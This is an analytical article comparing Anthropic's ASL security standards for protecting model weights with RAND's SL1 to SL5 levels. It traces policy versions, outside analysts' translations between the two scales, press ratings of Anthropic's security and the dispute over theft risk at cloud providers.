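The weapons threshold fits this reading too. CBRN-4 concerned moderately resourced state programmes, and most states of that kind could not mount an OC5 operation. Anthropic expected ASL-4 to be the right standard for that threshold. It allowed for a stronger standard only for AI research, where the thief might be any state.

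Anthropic's wording about ASL-4 also shouldn't be taken too literally, because its equally short description of ASL-3 in the same table left out that standard's exclusions. A full ASL-4 standard would probably have had exclusions too, and top-priority operations by the strongest states would have been obvious candidates.

SL4 is therefore the better guess, but only for outside attackers. SL4 includes everything in SL3, so it covers engineers who have access to the weights. Anthropic never said whether ASL-4 would cover them. In version 2.1, Anthropic described further work on insider risk as preparation for ASL-4, which suggests that the standard would have covered at least some of them. A standard against states would also have had a serious gap if it left out recruited employees, given how feasible RAND considered such recruitment.

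It is equally unclear how strong the protection would have been. RAND's SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, whereas Anthropic wrote only that ASL-4 "would protect" against theft. That could mean making theft difficult, making it almost impossible, or something in between.

### Where SL4 appears in version 3.0

Version 3.0 refers to SL4 much more clearly, but the reference is less binding. For each of four capability thresholds, Anthropic lists its own plans, which it intends to carry out whatever its competitors do, and its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It names a RAND level for two of the thresholds, SL4 in both cases, and only in the industry recommendations.

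| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Automated research and development |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer should argue | Attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the product or stolen weights | The same, for any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states |
| Security this would likely mean | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
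| Qualification | Depends on the strongest and most plausible attackers outside a credible governance regime | Should match the strongest plausible attackers outside such a regime; those inside it need not treat each other as threats to their weights |
| Insiders | No separate requirement | Even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
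| Anthropic's own plan | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development, with no security level named |

Anthropic recommends restrictions and monitoring inside the company for the threshold on sabotage by AI systems. It doesn't mention a RAND level for that threshold or for the one on less advanced weapons.

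The qualification about governance makes Anthropic's "SL4" less fixed than RAND's, because the security a developer needs also depends on which potential attackers have joined an agreement. If the United States, China and every other leading cyber power joined a credible agreement, developers would mainly have to guard against weaker states and private groups, and might need less than SL4. They might need more if one of the strongest states stayed out.

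No such regime exists today, so the strongest plausible attackers are the most capable intelligence services, which could easily give top priority to a model that automates AI research. Anthropic's rule for that threshold, read literally, therefore seems to call for something closer to SL5. The qualifiers "roughly" and "likely" allow for a standard above SL4, but a reader who sees only "RAND SL4" would miss that possibility.

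In some respects the recommendations go further than any RAND level. A developer should prevent unauthorised modification of its models, a problem RAND set aside. For automated research, the recommendation on insiders covers what employees might do with a model as well as what they might steal.

The comparison with version 2.1 also depends on whether ASL-4 meant SL4 or SL5. If it meant SL4, Anthropic now recommends for AI research the same level it used to call the minimum. If it meant SL5, Anthropic now recommends one level lower.

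### Later changes to the thresholds

In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic kept both references to SL4 word for word but rewrote the thresholds beside them, which changed when a developer should have this level of security.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons now requires less potential damage than it did in version 3.0, but it seems to require a more capable model. Under version 3.0, the test was whether a model could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The test is now whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could otherwise take such a weapon from design to deployment, and damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough.

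For AI research, the working test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There are now two ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

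Doubling the rate is a demanding requirement because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of gains, or about 81-fold.

The second test helps explain how Anthropic could announce in November 2026 that it had met the threshold without pointing to a model that could replace its researchers. Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 therefore already applies to Anthropic itself.

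Under version 2.2, a similar finding would probably have required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic would have had to define that standard. The comparison isn't exact, because AI R&D-5 concerned what a model could cause, while the new threshold can be met on the basis of a trend. Anthropic might also have been slower to announce the finding if it had triggered an expensive requirement. GovAI reports that Anthropic saw this incentive as a flaw in the old policy.

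### The quotation from RAND

When Anthropic published version 3.0, it argued that its higher ASLs might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that a certain level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

That judgement is about SL5, as Anthropic says in the same sentence. SecurityWeek's coverage of the RAND report quotes a similar statement, that protecting internet-connected models from "the most capable threat actors" is not currently feasible, which also refers to attackers at the top of the scale. Neither statement is about SL4, the level Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations.

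The quotation therefore supports Anthropic's decision only if its old policy required something like SL5. The policy may have required that for AI R&D-5, where Anthropic thought ASL-4 might not be enough, and Anthropic was writing about ASL-5 as well as ASL-4. But if ASL-4 security meant SL4, RAND's remark gives no reason to think a company couldn't reach it alone. Anthropic would need a different argument, such as that SL4 is too expensive for one company while its competitors spend less.

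Anthropic was more optimistic in versions 2.0 and 2.1, where it wrote that it believed the safeguards in its table were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The version 2.1 table included ASL-4 security. Anthropic may have changed its mind because of something it learned in the following eleven months, and putting ASL-3 into practice would have taught it a lot about the costs. But it cited no new evidence about SL4 in its announcement, and RAND's report was already ten months old when version 2.1 came out.

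Even for SL5, the quotation doesn't quite establish a need for collective action. Help from a national security agency is different from cooperation among rival AI companies, and a government could give it to only one of them. In its report, RAND drew the more practical conclusion that developers would need to start investing immediately if AI was going to improve rapidly.

### Why one company might not do it alone

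The better case for collective action rests more on the benefit of strong security than on whether it is possible. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights to SL4. A foreign intelligence service can steal from one of the other two. The careful company has spent money and slowed its research, and the world is only slightly safer. Anthropic makes this argument more generally in version 3.0, writing that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones paused.

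This argument is weaker when one company is ahead. If nobody else could match Anthropic's model, a thief could not get an equivalent by stealing from a competitor, so Anthropic's own security would largely determine whether the thief succeeded. Anthropic accepts this in an appendix on competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development and deployment as needed. The SL4 recommendation then comes close to being a requirement again.

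Under a second commitment, if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic would match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these commitments leave out the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He presumed that Anthropic would then proceed. Anthropic later said it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it did not promise to.

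### A requirement that became a recommendation

Mowshowitz welcomed the mention of SL4 and the attention to insiders, but objected that Anthropic no longer binds itself to anything. It asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, and presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. He also noticed that Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry recommendation for less advanced weapons, and inferred that where it doesn't say this, it presumably doesn't expect to. Anthropic also says this for the sabotage threshold, but not for either of the two thresholds that mention SL4.

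GovAI agreed that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments, but viewed the new policy more favourably overall. It noted that, from version 2.0, the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The requirement for ASL-4 security was therefore less firm than it looked. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to keep a commitment it would not follow in practice.

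Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy but was giving his own views, made a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, and acknowledged that it had been easy to think Anthropic could not go back on its commitments. But he stressed that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

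The escape clause isn't a full answer to the critics, because the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to reach ASL-4 security unless it could point to a competitor's behaviour. Now it has to justify falling short of SL4 only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are all careful. To use the clause, Anthropic would also have had to lower its standards openly and at a specific time, when people could have challenged the decision.

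Anthropic rejected the option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet and then announcing that it had met them, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Naming an outside standard makes that harder to do quietly, because Anthropic can't rewrite RAND's definition of SL4. Anthropic also promised that its Risk Reports would address gaps between its own security and its recommendations for the industry.

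### The security goals in the Roadmap

For its own security, Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company calls these goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) does not express the security goals in terms of RAND's levels, so achieving all of them would not by itself show that the company had reached SL4.

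| Goal | Target date | Progress reported by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Under way; Anthropic added the physical security of data centres, and platform security |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
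| A small prototype of Anthropic's work under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
| A way to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Working prototype |

The first goal is probably the most relevant to SL4. Anthropic describes it as major hardening against attempts to compromise its weights and training. Like RAND, it reasons that security depends on the weakest link. Anthropic added data centres to the goal because it is building more of its own. RAND's ratings partly support that choice, since getting past physical access controls is one of the attacks that become much more feasible at OC4. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public Roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close to SL4 the full list would bring it.

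The last two goals came from what Anthropic calls "moonshot" research, meant to achieve unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Those attackers fit OC5 better than OC4, so Anthropic is researching defences for a higher level than the one it recommends to the industry.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and revised goals, lists several candidate projects from February 2026, of which Anthropic planned to start between one and three by April. One was a trial in which all staff, including researchers, would use models through an interface without access to the raw weights, and another was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles. Both would have addressed the insiders whom ASL-3 security excludes from its scope, and the first resembles one of RAND's measures for SL3. Anthropic chose the extreme-security prototype and the method for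 checking outputs. The method mainly defends against tampering with a model, and protection against tampering doesn't count towards any of RAND's levels.

In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the extreme-security prototype by four and a half months to speed up the broader hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it was somewhat more positive. It had tested how much productivity its staff would lose, had begun adding some of the controls to its real systems, and planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future".

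Moving people from speculative research to basic hardening was arguably right, because an attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. The timing is more worrying. Anthropic had thought AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to achieve most of its Roadmap goals by then. It announced that it had met the threshold in November 2026, almost eight months before the target date for its main security goal.

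## How outside analysts translate between the two scales

Anthropic never assigned a RAND level to ASL-3 or ASL-4 security, so outside analysts have had to make their own translations, and few have published one. The two clearest both concern ASL-4, and they contradict each other. Nobody seems to have explicitly equated ASL-3 with SL3 or any other RAND level. Many people mention both scales together, which is easy to mistake for a translation.

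An analyst can compare the attackers that two standards are meant to stop, or the security measures they call for. A third method is to look up which RAND level another company recommends for the capability that triggers an ASL standard.

### Matching the attackers

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (27 August 2025) that ASL-4 "is like SL5". He made the remark in brackets, without arguing for it or saying how confident he was. He presumably based it on the sentence he had just quoted, in which Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 would protect weights from "state-level adversaries".

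GovAI read the same phrase differently. In an analysis last updated on 17 March 2026, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. They state in a footnote, without qualification, that the old policy called this the "ASL-4 security standard", although they also write that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

A third reading dates from 2024, before Anthropic had attached the phrase to ASL-4. An Anthropic researcher, giving a personal view, expected ASL-4 security to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. One critic took this to mean roughly SL4 and objected that this level was too weak for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. The researcher's description fits SL4 well, but it was not company policy, and Anthropic left out that exception when it later described ASL-4.

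None of these readings depends on insiders. Stein-Perlman and GovAI disagree because they mean different things by protection against states. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic the only company that says it wants such protection, but he also noted that Google DeepMind's plans go up to SL4. These claims are consistent only if SL4 doesn't count as protection against states, and GovAI thinks it does. RAND's definition falls between the two views. SL4 should stop most of the standard operations that states run but not their top-priority ones, a distinction that both translations leave out.

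The version of the policy may also have played a part. Stein-Perlman was writing about version 2.2, which doesn't mention any RAND level. GovAI was writing about version 3.0, where Anthropic names SL4 beside its threshold for automated AI research, and may have assumed that the older policy called for the same level. That inference is natural, but it depends on Anthropic having kept the level of security the same while changing who has to provide it.

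Stein-Perlman came close to equating ASL-3 with SL3. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of August 2025, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He then quoted Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, and commented, "If true, that's adequate." He therefore thought protection against those attackers would be enough for models that called for SL3, but he did not say the two standards were equal.

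He also doubted the claim because version 2.2 excludes insiders who can get access to systems that process weights. He argued that many attackers can hack an insider, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. If he is right, the exclusion also weakens the part of ASL-3 that appears to match SL3.

The argument is strong but not conclusive, because some defences can expose a gang that has taken over an engineer's laptop without exposing a dishonest engineer. For example, a colleague would expose the gang by asking the engineer about a request for access, but a dishonest engineer would have an answer ready.

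Short descriptions of the attackers can mislead anyone who uses this method. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a conference talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL3 as security "strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups". In the summary of version 2.2, Anthropic describes ASL-3 as "highly protected against non-state attackers". Neither description mentions insiders, whom RAND includes in SL3 and Anthropic largely excludes from ASL-3, so the two standards look more alike than they are. The speaker was also explaining how companies typically arrange their security tiers, not translating ASL-3.

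### Matching the measures

Nobody appears to have published a control-by-control translation of ASL-3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives an idea of the work involved. It builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls and plans a detailed mapping to SL5 from Impact Level 6, the US Department of Defense's level for cloud systems that hold secret information. Such a mapping is feasible because both levels have lists of controls to compare.

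Analysts have had much less to compare in ASL-3 since version 2.0, in which Anthropic (2024) mostly stated what its security should achieve and then listed controls it expected to include. Analysts who match individual measures have to decide whether to count these expected controls as part of the standard. ASL-3 looks fairly close to SL3 if they do, but if they count only firm requirements, the standard has too little text to match it to any level.

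Ratings of safety policies don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Security against theft is only one part of the score, which also covers how a company identifies risks and who makes its decisions. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, which doesn't by itself make the weights harder to steal.

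The researchers also assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not how good it was, so a policy could score well and still describe security that a syndicate would defeat. A score of 34 percent has no sensible equivalent among RAND's levels.

### Matching the capability

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a starting point for comparing what companies do about the same danger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes 12 companies' policies side by side and leaves any translation to the reader. Google DeepMind's policy is the most useful, because it recommends a numbered security level for each dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of its ratings of AI companies, describes these levels as mapped to RAND's.

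The table pairs Anthropic's thresholds in version 2.2 with the nearest ones in DeepMind's policy. The pairing is a matter of judgement because the companies word their thresholds differently.

| Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic's security standard | Nearest DeepMind threshold | DeepMind's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm, at severe scale | SL2 |
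| Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | ASL-3 | Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | SL3 |
| Dramatically accelerates effective scaling | ASL-4 at minimum | The same threshold, or full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | SL3 or SL4 |

On this evidence, ASL-3 corresponds to SL2 or SL3, and ASL-4 to SL3 or SL4. The table does not support Stein-Perlman's SL5, because DeepMind's recommendations stop at SL4.

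That is weak evidence against him, because anyone who matches capabilities assumes that two companies facing the same danger want the same security, and one may be more cautious. DeepMind recommends SL2 for the weapons threshold, while Stein-Perlman considered SL2 inadequate for the models of 2025 and preferred SL3. He said that assurance of safety would take SL5, but that even a careful company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful ones would rush it. The level someone recommends for a capability therefore depends partly on cost and competition. DeepMind makes a similar allowance when it says that the whole field must adopt SL4.

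Comparing ASL-3 with Microsoft's policy instead of DeepMind's also changes its RAND equivalent from SL2 to SL3. Microsoft promises security against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for models it rates as high-risk, which is very close to RAND's wording for SL3. A model can qualify as high-risk if it meaningfully helps someone of medium skill, such as a person with a STEM education, to develop and deliver a known weapon of this kind. That threshold is at least as close to Anthropic's weapons threshold as DeepMind's is.

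A company's security level may not match the RAND level with a similar name. DeepMind says only that its levels indicate goals and principles in line with RAND's framework, and it expects the measures behind them to change substantially. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a "Security level 3" that should resist concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes, which makes it closer to RAND's SL4 than to SL3.

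DeepMind has revised its thresholds as well. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman quoted DeepMind's SL4 threshold as full automation of the AI research pipeline. By December, METR was quoting the version about any Google team. A translation that relies on another company's policy should give the dates of both policies.

### ASL-3 after May 2025, by all three methods

The three methods give different levels for ASL-3 as version 2.2 amended it.

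If analysts compare the levels by the attackers they are meant to stop, and consider only private outsiders such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, ASL-3 matches SL3. SL3 also covers engineers with access to the weights, so ASL-3 falls short of it when insiders are included. A strict analyst would then match ASL-3 to SL2, which RAND did not extend to insiders. Even that match is imperfect, because SL2 should stop a lone hacker with $10,000, but ASL-3 formally excludes that hacker if a state sent them to attack Anthropic.

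To match measures, one can check what Anthropic wrote against six of the measures RAND recommends for SL3:

- Anthropic expected to minimise access to the weights and to monitor its systems continuously, which covers two of the six.
- It expected renowned outside experts to test its defences, but did not say that they would play the part of insiders.
- It promised to mitigate only basic insider risk.
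- It did not mention interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, or a working assumption that attackers may have zero-days.

The ASL-3 standard as written therefore requires less than the SL3 benchmark. This doesn't show that ASL-3 is equivalent to SL2, because Anthropic could meet its standard with more controls than it listed, or with different ones. This method can show that ASL-3 doesn't require everything in the SL3 benchmark, but it can't assign ASL-3 a RAND level.

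Matching capabilities gives SL2 or SL3, depending on the threshold and the company.

| Method | Level for ASL-3 after May 2025 | Before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, private outsiders only | SL3 | The same |
| Attackers, including insiders | Roughly SL2 | Close to SL3 |
| Measures | Less than the SL3 benchmark, with no definite level | Slightly closer to SL3 |
| Capability, weapons threshold in DeepMind's policy | SL2 | The same |
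| Capability, weapons threshold in Microsoft's policy | Close to SL3 | The same |
| Capability, AI research threshold in DeepMind's policy | SL3 | The same |

The last column shows a serious weakness of matching capabilities. The amendment changed which thieves ASL-3 should stop but left the capability thresholds alone, so anyone using this method would have missed it. The method can also suggest that security changed when it didn't. In March 2025, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 would be enough for a model able to replace entry-level researchers, though it had previously expected such a model to need more. That changed which capabilities an analyst would look up in DeepMind's policy, although ASL-3 would still have stopped the same attackers.

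The most reliable method is to compare the attackers each standard is meant to stop, because RAND defines its levels by who should fail to steal the weights. The remaining disagreement about ASL-3 is almost entirely about insiders, since an analyst can defend rating it SL3 only by leaving them out. RAND's hedged wording has little effect on this rating, though it matters a great deal for ASL-4.

A single number is a poor summary of either result. A more accurate translation of ASL-3 would be SL3 against private outsiders and less than SL3 against insiders. Rating it SL2 overall would wrongly imply that it offers little protection against a well-funded criminal gang, and an overall rating of SL3 would imply that it should stop a dishonest engineer.

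### Replies from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's staff do not appear to have publicly endorsed or rejected any of these translations. One employee did respond to a critic who said Anthropic fails its own standard. The critic argued that ASL-3 covers theft by people at the cloud companies that run Claude, since they aren't Anthropic's insiders, and that Anthropic isn't highly protected against them. The employee agreed that ASL-3 covers such people, at least those who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. However, their impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against every group the standard covers. They added that this was not their decision and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

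The critic objected that authorisation was irrelevant, because Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process weights. Under that definition, a technician at a cloud company would be out of scope if people outside Anthropic count as insiders. The employee's reading keeps the technician in scope, which brings ASL-3 somewhat closer to SL3. Anthropic's own engineers with authorised access are still out of scope, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equal.

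The employee also said that Anthropic might still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident. That is reassuring about how the company would respond, but it doesn't affect the translation, because a RAND level describes which attempted thefts should fail.

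## Where Anthropic's actual security falls on RAND's scale

Comparing ASL-3 with RAND's levels shows what security Anthropic aimed for, but not which level it has reached. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, because ASL-3 doesn't cover threats from engineers with access to the weights. It could also have reached SL3 without promising to, by exceeding its own standard. The public evidence mostly suggests that its security is around SL3 or slightly below, but none of that evidence would satisfy an auditor.

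### The ratings of December 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) appeared in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026. In it, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop a country like China.

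Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report independently.

"At or just below" covers two results. A company at SL3 would probably stop both a criminal gang and a dishonest engineer, whereas a company just below it might fail against either. RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3, and its benchmarks are cumulative, so a strict assessor would put a company that lacks a single SL3 measure at SL2. "Just below SL3" probably means the company has most of the measures. Rosen's statement fits only the lower result. Some of the coverage doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, the summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, while the article itself puts them at or below it.

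It is also unclear where the companies fall short. Faisal describes level 3 as enough to keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, but doesn't mention insiders. A reader could conclude that Anthropic can't quite keep out criminals, when the shortfall might be in its protection against its own staff.

Rosen's proposed improvements hint at this but don't settle it. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. RAND recommends restricting access to the weights at SL3, so protection against insiders may be part of the shortfall. But Rosen was also talking about defence against states, which requires more than SL3. She acknowledged that such measures could slow the development of new models, and argued that the companies would benefit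 from the government's classified threat assessments and expertise.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to. On either reading of the ratings, Anthropic is at least one level below SL4, the level it recommends for developers whose models have reached its AI research threshold.

### What is unknown about the reviews

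Sources differ on who reviewed Anthropic's security, and possibly on how much access the reviewers had. Anthropic named RAND, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards the reviewers used. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), describes new assessments carried out "at" Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests more access than Anthropic described, though it may just be loose wording.

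The public also doesn't know when the reviews took place, what evidence the reviewers had, or whether they checked Anthropic's security against RAND's list of measures or estimated which attackers it could stop. The two methods can give different answers because a company may lack a listed measure but make up for it with another.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason to be less confident in the rating, but not to assume the true level is higher. Reviewers without access could miss secret controls, but they could just as easily miss an exception that lets fifty people bypass a control. Companies usually publicise their controls more readily than their exceptions, so a review based on public documents could well be too generous.

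A single rating for a whole company also oversimplifies. EconoTimes points out that the level applies to the companies, not to their models. RAND's definitions apply to a system, and Anthropic doesn't protect all its systems equally. In February 2026, for example, it gave ASL-3 protection to Opus 4.6 but not to the less capable Haiku 4.5. A company-wide level could describe the best-protected weights, the worst-protected ones or something in between.

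### Anthropic's own account

According to the analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic said in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 that ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of stopping either group.

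This admission clearly rules out SL4, which should stop most standard state operations. Its implications for SL3 are less clear because Anthropic grouped insiders and states together, and a company that could stop insiders but not states would also fall short of that combined standard. Still, SL3 requires protection against engineers with access to the weights, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have it. Rosen's judgement that the company is not fully at SL3 is therefore consistent with what Anthropic has published.

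The claim about other developers deserves less weight because Anthropic presumably knows much less about its competitors' security than about its own. It also has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide. The December ratings support the claim for OpenAI, but they don't cover Google DeepMind or anyone else.

Anthropic's August account is close to its February one, with the same examples of attackers in scope and the same ten notable controls. In February, Anthropic said it excluded some attackers because it had not yet invested enough in security. In August it still excluded them, and it redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic limits outgoing data, for example, but not whether one of the redacted caveats concerns that limit.

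Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect that protecting its model weights will get harder. It is using more computing power from providers whose security is uneven, which gives attackers more places to try. Its models are improving faster than its defences. And as it makes other ways of obtaining a model's abilities more difficult, such as training a copycat on the model's answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. If Anthropic is right, a company could keep every control it has today and still fall to a lower level on RAND's scale.

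### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic's reliance on other companies' computers had already led to a dispute over whether it met ASL-3 at all. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the weights can be no more secure than the machines they run on, many of which belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. His argument has six steps:

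1. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and a cloud company could have one.
2. No exclusion applies. A cloud company's staff are not Anthropic's insiders. The company has no state backing and would not need a novel chain of zero-days, so it is not one of the ten or so excluded groups either.
3. Copies of Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres, judging by how many regions offer Claude to cloud customers.
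4. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to some of those machines, for instance by altering access logs or redirecting network traffic.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a machine without too much difficulty.
6. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against every attacker that ASL-3 covers.

The second and fifth steps are the most open to challenge. For the fifth, Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on the measures data centres would need to take to make this kind of extraction much harder. He wrote that most of these measures were not yet standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers didn't fully comply with them.

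Another forum user replied that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read the data on it. Amazon's Nitro System, which runs its cloud servers, is designed so that no employee, however senior, can access customers' data. The security company NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking its security.

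NCC Group's finding is good evidence that Amazon's systems are protected against a rogue administrator, but weaker evidence that they are protected against a team that can take a machine apart with its employer's approval. The finding covers only Amazon. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into, perhaps even for outsiders, but said he was not at all confident of this.

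Anthropic's staff mostly contested the second step. Jason Clinton, by then the company's deputy chief information security officer, first replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka agreed that this would resolve his concern if it meant that even a team with an executive's support would fail. By Habryka's account, Clinton then said that the May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

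Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, also said at first that the amendment put such a theft out of scope. That is true only if a cloud company's executives count as insiders. When Habryka pressed him on the definition of an insider, Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. On his reading, cloud staff without that authorisation would be in scope, and he said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

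The defence had therefore changed from the claim that the standard didn't cover this to the claim that it did and that Anthropic met it. Only the second claim is reassuring about the security of the weights, and Karnofsky offered it only as an impression. Clinton was better placed to know, but he gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

The number of people the standard leaves out depends heavily on the definition of a sophisticated insider. Habryka thought the broad reading counted 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and expected fewer people to meet the definition outside Anthropic than inside it.

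They also disagreed about whether anyone would attempt such a theft. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky doubted that such teams existed, or that executives would approve a theft unless AI became far more capable. The low odds of an attempt reduce the actual risk, and Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. But they don't show that Anthropic met ASL-3, which concerns only whether an attempt would succeed.

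Much of this argument doesn't matter on RAND's scale. OC3 includes both insiders and industrial espionage organisations, so a small theft by a cloud company's staff is an OC3 attack under either label. RAND's levels also cover copies of the weights on other organisations' machines. If Habryka was right that a competent team could extract the weights fairly easily, Anthropic was below SL3 in November 2025, whether or not it was breaking its own policy. This would not follow if the theft drew on so much of a cloud company's money and staff that it exceeded OC3.

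### Other estimates and actual break-ins

Few others have rated AI companies' security on RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that companies use internally, rates the leading developers as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Unlike much of the December coverage, it mentions that SL3 includes insider threats. But it gives one level for the whole industry, and it calls a recent cluster of security incidents at Anthropic concerning.

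Older judgements are harsher but don't use RAND's scale. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and found the defences against espionage at some of the top labs pitiful. That was eleven months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so it is poor evidence of the company's current security. In a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team said the team had only two members in 2022, both part-time. Compared with that starting point, even a rating just below SL3 is a considerable improvement.

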